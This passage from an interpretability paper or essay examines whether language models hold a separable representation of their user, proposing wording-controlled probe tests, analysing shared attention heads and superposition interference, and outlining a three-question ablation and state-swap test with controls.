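Garg writes that a proper test needs data in which the wording doesn't cue the attribute. The attribute could instead follow from the meaning of the conversation, without depending on any particular words. The conversation must still indicate the attribute in some way, because a chatbot has no other evidence about its user.

Other probes have passed tests of this kind. Garg tested probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training only on comparisons of numbers, the probes classified statements about Spanish translations with 97% accuracy. A word classifier trained on the same comparisons was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that detect which capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with misleading wording. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were right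 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that had only the text.

A similar test for users could begin every conversation with "Ali and I are in the same classroom. One of us is the teacher and the other is a pupil." The next sentence would be one of these:

- "I am the teacher." (The user is an adult.)
- "I am the pupil." (The user is a child.)
- "Ali is the teacher." (The user is a child.)
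- "Ali is the pupil." (The user is an adult.)

Every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, appears equally often with adults and with children, so a classifier that only adds up evidence from words and pairs can't get all four cases right. The test would also expose a probe that only detects a child somewhere in the conversation, because every conversation has one.

A more flexible classifier could learn the pattern from these sentences. Researchers should therefore train both the probe and the word classifier on ordinary conversations and use the classroom only for testing. If the probe still distinguished the adults from the children and the word classifier didn't, the probe would be detecting something about the user.

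The classroom sentences practically state the answer, so a second test should use indirect clues. The user could ask for help with a paragraph full of childish spelling mistakes and say either "I wrote this" or "Ali wrote this". The mistakes would be the same in both versions, but only the first would suggest that the user is a child. A probe that reacts to the spelling would output "child" even when the user says Ali wrote the paragraph.

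A third test could use the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues labelled each conversation with the age given to the role-playing model, but a user model can be wrong. When DeepSeek V4 took a 17-year-old's formal answer for the work of a 28-year-old, an accurate probe for its user model should have output 28. A word classifier trained to predict the model's judgements might make the same mistake, since formal wording could mislead both. The test therefore needs conversations where that classifier and the model disagree. If the probe matches the model's judgement in most of them, it is detecting more than word counts.

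## Whether shared heads and features can still form a module

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a cardiologist and my brother Ali is a gardener. He takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for his back?" To answer well, a chatbot has to represent that the user has medical training, that Ali does not, and that the two drugs together can cause bleeding. Suppose also that a probe detects the user's expertise and has passed every test of whether it is only picking up on wording. Researchers trace the heads and features that produce the representation it reads, and find that they also help to represent Ali and his medicine.

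It may seem to follow that user inference has no module. But a network can share machinery between the user and the task content in three ways, with different consequences:

- In a *shared channel*, one attention head moves both kinds of information. For example, a head might copy both "cardiologist" and "warfarin" to the end of the message.
- With a *shared feature*, one direction means "medical expert", whoever the expert is.
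- With a *shared state*, the user model can't change without changing the task content. If someone turned the cardiologist into a gardener, the model would also get Ali's medicine wrong.

Under the weights view, a shared head rules out a separate user module if the module would have to include that head, because the head has strong links to the parts that handle content. It also rules one out under the ablation view if the units are heads, though smaller units might still be separate. The state view is unaffected because it does not require separate machinery.

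The ablation view also fails for smaller units when a feature is shared. If the model has only one direction for "medical expert", removing it makes the model worse at representing both Ali and the user. The state view holds only if the model also tracks whose expertise it is, so that someone can change how it represents the user's expertise without changing how it represents Ali's.

If the state is shared, the state view is wrong. The reuse view is compatible with all three kinds of sharing and predicts the first two, but not a shared state. For example, people use the same skills to understand two characters in a novel, but they can change their minds about one without changing their minds about the other.

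But the user model should sometimes affect the task content. "How should I treat a bad cough?" is probably about a patient if a doctor asks it, and about the user's own cough otherwise, so a model should be able to reinterpret the question when its user model changes. A test for a shared state therefore needs questions that the text settles regardless of who is asking, such as which medicine Ali takes.

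### Attention heads with several jobs

Most attention heads seem to be shared between different jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention output and calculated how much of each feature came from each head. For each head, they then looked at the ten features with the largest share from that head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different jobs.

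Deciding whether ten features are related takes human judgement, so the researchers checked one head without the autoencoder. It seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8", and to help complete the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They ablated the heads in its layer one at a time, and removing this one harmed performance the most on both tasks. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head, in another model, that predicts the next item in a sequence, completes acronyms and copies earlier words.

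*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head shows that it matters but not what it does. A head can also help one task and hinder another. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a small network in which three heads learned to solve two problems, and one head contributed negatively to the first and positively to the second. In the colour task that Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium, the inhibition heads were active, but replacing their output with output from a different text made the answers slightly better. A head that is active both when a model judges the user and when it judges Ali may therefore be useful for only one of those judgements.

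### How one head carries two signals

An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors at earlier tokens and multiplies it by a matrix *W*. Suppose the vector at "cardiologist" contains two signals, *u* for "the user is a medical expert" and *t* for "this conversation is about medicine", with strengths *a* and *b*. The head then copies

*W*(*au* + *bt*) = *aWu* + *bWt*

Each signal comes out in its own direction, and its strength doesn't depend on the other's. A later part of the network can pick out either one.

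The head is more constrained in where its signals come from, because it has only one set of attention weights. If it attends to "cardiologist", it does so for both signals. It can drop one of them only through *W*, which passes on far fewer directions than the residual stream contains (128 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). According to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), heads seem to read from fairly distinct parts of the stream and write to slightly less distinct ones, but the effect is very weak.

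Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split heads into smaller units using a standard decomposition of the matrix:

*W* = σ₁*p*₁*q*₁ᵀ + σ₂*p*₂*q*₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the signal along one direction, *q*, and writes it along another, *p*, with a strength of σ. The reading directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the writing directions. Ahmad and colleagues multiplied each term by a number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to reproduce the model's behaviour with as few terms as possible. On tasks such as choosing between "he" and "she", a small share of the terms was enough. They report that heads known for copying names contain several overlapping functions along different directions.

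*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) also found that a few directions inside certain heads encoded the condition for choosing items from a list. So the same head could carry a user signal and a content signal along different directions, and ablating one direction might remove only one of the signals. However, some functions span several heads, as did about 25% of the attention units that the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) learned.

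### How overlapping directions interfere

Two signals in the same activations are fully separate only if their directions are at right angles. Let *u* and *t* have length 1, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them. If the activations are *h* = *au* + *bt*, then reading the user signal along *u* gives

*u* · *h* = *a* + *cb*

The second term is interference from the content. If both signals have a strength of 1 and *c* is 0.05, the reading is 1.05, an error of 5%. If the user isn't an expert (*a* = 0) but the conversation is intensely medical (*b* = 10), the reading is 0.5, halfway to "expert".

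Steering causes the reverse interference. Adding *Nu* to the activations raises the content signal, read along *t*, by *cN*. With the same cosine of *c* = 0.05, steering at a strength of *N* = 10 raises it by 0.5.

Removing the user direction does much less harm. Before removal, the reading along *t* is *b* + *ca*. Afterwards it is

*b*(1 − *c*²)

The content signal loses only 0.25% of its strength when *c* = 0.05, but 49% when *c* = 0.7. A small overlap may therefore be harmless when researchers remove a direction but cause visible side effects when they steer strongly along it.

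If these were the only two signals, the network could avoid the interference by reading the user signal along (*u* − *ct*)/(1 − *c*²) instead, which gives 1 for *u* and 0 for *t*. Superposition rules out this solution because, with more features than dimensions, generally no direction reads one feature and is at right angles to all the others.

Interference from different features also adds up. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 100 other features are active at a strength of 1, their effects partly cancel and typically add up to √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. In a head with 128 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.088, so the same 100 features would produce interference of about 0.88, nearly as strong as the signal. Interference of 0.88 would activate a neuron that responds only to inputs above 0.5, while 0.16 would not. Training can choose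 better directions than random ones, and a head doesn't have to pass on every feature, so these figures only indicate how quickly interference can build up.

Superposition works best for features that are rarely active together. A user's expertise may matter throughout a conversation, whatever the topic, so its feature would often be active at the same time as features for content. Training would then favour a direction for expertise that is nearly orthogonal to the content directions, though nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

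There is some evidence that signals about two user attributes mostly add, although their sum leaves out a good deal of the combined effect. Yan and colleagues compared conversations containing cues to two attributes with conversations containing cues to only one. In Llama-3-8B, the change in activations from race and gender cues together was roughly 0.84 times the change from race cues plus 0.80 times the change from gender cues. Across all five models and three pairs of attributes, subtracting such a sum from the combined change left a remainder about 35% as long as the combined change itself, compared with 56% when only one attribute was used.

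### Whether "expert" means the same for the user and for Ali

The closest evidence on shared features is in Bogdan and Lindsey's *Slot Machines* (2026). They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each hinting at one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. Their probe consisted of several classifiers and learned which one to use for each character at each point in the text. One classifier specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. Their weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so a single token could carry two characters' traits in nearly separate directions. Bogdan and Lindsey call these representations the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*.

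In another version, the user and the assistant took turns describing people, and each described themselves once. The user might write, "Me: I find myself drawn to jigsaw puzzles." The same classifiers read the user's own trait at the same positions as a character's, with no detectable difference, so the user had no special slot. On this evidence, the token for "gardener" in the message about Ali might carry Ali's occupation in the current-entity slot and the user's in the prior-entity slot.

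This supports the reuse view, but the probe predicted only traits, so it could easily have missed any separate marker for the user. The users also described themselves openly as part of a game.

The model also doesn't use everything that the probe can read. Bogdan and Lindsey replaced the activations for one character with activations from another text, then asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall. The answer changed when they replaced the activations on the character's own tokens, but replacing the copy of that character's information on the next character's tokens had almost no effect. Replacing the copy did affect the answer to "Who came after Alice?" A researcher who changed the model's representation of the user's expertise in only one place might therefore change some answers and not others.

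Sharing can also be partial. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared first-person sentences about pain with matching third-person sentences. The cosine between the first-person and third-person pain directions was 0.73, 0.67 and 0.63 in three models. By the formula above, removing the first-person direction would take away 40% to 53% of a signal along the third-person one. First-person sentences scored about twice as high on the first-person pain direction as third-person sentences did, for example 6.0 compared with 2.9 in Llama.

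The pronoun alone did not explain this difference. In random pairs of one first-person and one third-person sentence, the first-person sentence scored higher 80% to 86% of the time when the sentences were about pain, but only 58% to 63% of the time for control sentences. The study concerns pain rather than users' attributes, but a model could represent "expert" in a similar way, with one partly shared direction that responds more strongly to the user than to Ali.

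### A test with three tasks

To distinguish a user module from a module for people in general, researchers could ask three questions about each conversation:

1. Does the user have medical training?
2. Does Ali have medical training?
3. Does Ali take warfarin or metformin?

The second question is the third-person control, which differs from the first only in whose attribute it concerns. The third question concerns only task content.

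Suppose the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time. Researchers find the attention heads that matter for the first question and ablate them. Separately, they swap the user state with the state from a conversation in which the user has the other occupation. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Intervention | Points lost on the user | Points lost on Ali | Points lost on the medicine | Gap |
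|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the heads | 40 | 38 | 20 | 11 |
| Swapping the user state | 70 | 4 | 1 | 67.5 |

The gap is the loss on the user question minus the average loss on the other two, so for the heads it is 40 − (38 + 20)/2 = 11. (The specificity gap is a different comparison, because it measures one task under several ablations. This gap measures several tasks under one intervention.)

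In this example, removing the heads harms the model's answers about Ali almost as much as its answers about the user, so the heads are not a user module. Swapping the user state changes little else, so that state is separable. Both can be true because heads that gather information about everyone can still write the result for the user in a separate direction.

The losses in the two rows are on different scales. Ablation removes information, so at worst the model should guess, lowering accuracy to 50%, a loss of 45 points. A swap supplies the opposite information and could in principle lower accuracy to zero, so it is safer to compare losses within each row. For the heads, the loss on Ali is 95% of the loss on the user. For the state, it is 6%.

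The average can also hide the most important comparison, the one with Ali, so researchers should report it separately. If ablating the heads had lowered performance by 40, 38 and 0 points, the gap would have risen to 21 points, but the heads would have been no more specific to the user.

Researchers should also look for a double dissociation by checking whether swapping Ali's state changes the answers about Ali but not about the user.

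| User | Ali | Content | Likely explanation | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss | Small loss | Small loss | Something specific to the user | Ablation view if researchers removed parts; state view if they swapped a state |
| Large loss | Large loss | Small loss | A module for persons, not for users | Reuse view |
| Large loss | Small loss | Large loss | The user model and the content are entangled | None; after a swap, evidence against the state view |
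| Large loss | Large loss | Large loss | General machinery, or damage to the whole model | Reuse view, but only if random ablation does much less harm |
| Small loss | Large loss | Small loss | The search found units for the wrong person | None |
| Small loss | Small loss | Small loss | The wrong units, or other units compensating | None |

The last column omits the weights view because the test does not measure connections. A result like the one in the first row would support that view only if the units had come from clustering the weights.

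The second row would look exactly like the first if the researchers had left out the question about Ali. A module for persons would be an interesting discovery, and it would fit the ablation view if the research question were how a model represents people. But removing the module would also make a chatbot worse at understanding the people its users ask about.

### Controls the test needs

Some of these results could have other explanations, so the test needs several controls:

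- Matched random ablation. Researchers should ablate random heads of the same number in the same layers, and swap random directions of the same size.
- Minimal pairs. The two conversations in a swap should differ as little as possible apart from who has the medical training.
- More than one unit size. The test should cover heads, neurons and features, since *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found specific circuits at one size and unspecific ones at another in the same models.
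- Data with a low wording floor.

Four sentences would meet the second and fourth requirements:

- "I'm a cardiologist and Ali is a gardener."
- "I'm a gardener and Ali is a cardiologist."
- "Ali is a gardener and I'm a cardiologist."
- "Ali is a cardiologist and I'm a gardener."

As in the classroom sentences, single words and neighbouring pairs don't reveal which person is the user. Reversing the order also controls for position, which matters because Bogdan and Lindsey found that the first character in a list stayed readable for longer than most later ones. Three-word strings such as "I'm a cardiologist" still reveal the answer, so a further version should replace the occupations with indirect clues.

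Comparison with a random ablation cannot show on its own that an effect is specific. Yan and colleagues weakened the direction for race in Qwen3-8B, in conversations with cues to both race and age. The share of films stereotypically associated with the user's race fell by about 13 percentage points, while weakening a random direction changed it by only 0.1 points. But weakening the race direction also reduced the share of age-stereotyped films by about 10 points, so the effect was not specific to race.

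The test also needs enough questions. With 200 questions per task, chance typically moves a score of 95% by about 1.5 points, so a loss of 4 points would be hard to tell from a loss of 1 point. To claim that a swap left something unaffected, researchers should decide before the test what loss is small enough to ignore, then ask enough questions to detect a larger one.

### Whether this makes modules too cheap

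Interventions alone may be too weak a test for a module. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a search could probably find a direction that changes the model's answer to "Does the user own a dog?", and other directions for cats and left-handedness. If changing one answer were enough to make a direction a module, the number of modules in a model would depend on how many questions people thought to ask.

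But the intervention must both change the intended answer and leave many other tasks unharmed, including tasks not used in the search. Suppose a typical intervention has an 80% chance of leaving any one task unharmed. If the tasks were independent, it would leave all of 50 tasks unharmed with a probability of 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. Real tasks are related, so the true probability would be higher, but an intervention would still be unlikely to pass a long and varied list of tasks by luck.

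Results so far suggest that even a short list of requirements is hard to meet. Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of one user attribute without affecting another in 18 settings. The targeted stereotypes fell significantly in seven settings, and the other attribute's stereotypes stayed unchanged in only three of those. In the clearest case, in Mistral, gender-stereotyped films fell by 16.9 percentage points while race-stereotyped films changed by 0.4. Yan and colleagues had already subtracted the overlap with the other attribute's direction, so that overlap alone doesn't explain the low success rate.

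The interventions were sometimes much stronger than removal. They multiplied the signal along the chosen direction by 1 − α, with α as high as 5. At α = 1 the signal disappears, but at α = 5 it becomes four times as strong with the opposite sign. At that strength, scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by at most 2.8 points, and with exact removal they stayed within 0.6 points of normal. An intervention can therefore leave general ability largely intact even when it fails to separate two user attributes, so a good score on a general test is weak evidence of selectivity.

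The reply answers the objection that every direction would be a module. But a state that passes 50 selectivity tests is only the product of user inference. Someone who thinks a module must do the inferring can accept that the state passes every test and still deny that user inference is modular.

### How much of the test exists

No published study appears to have run the whole test. Bogdan and Lindsey come closest to the third-person control, but they compared users with characters only by probing, and they intervened only on characters. Holmov and colleagues changed a user state but didn't measure a third person's attributes or the model's grasp of the content. Apart from the test of general knowledge, Yan and colleagues tested for selectivity only between attributes of the user.

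Researchers could combine the existing methods fairly easily. They could change the user vector of Holmov and colleagues in conversations where the user and Ali have opposite occupations, and ask the three questions. They could then ablate the heads and neurons that matter for the first question, using the same model and conversations.
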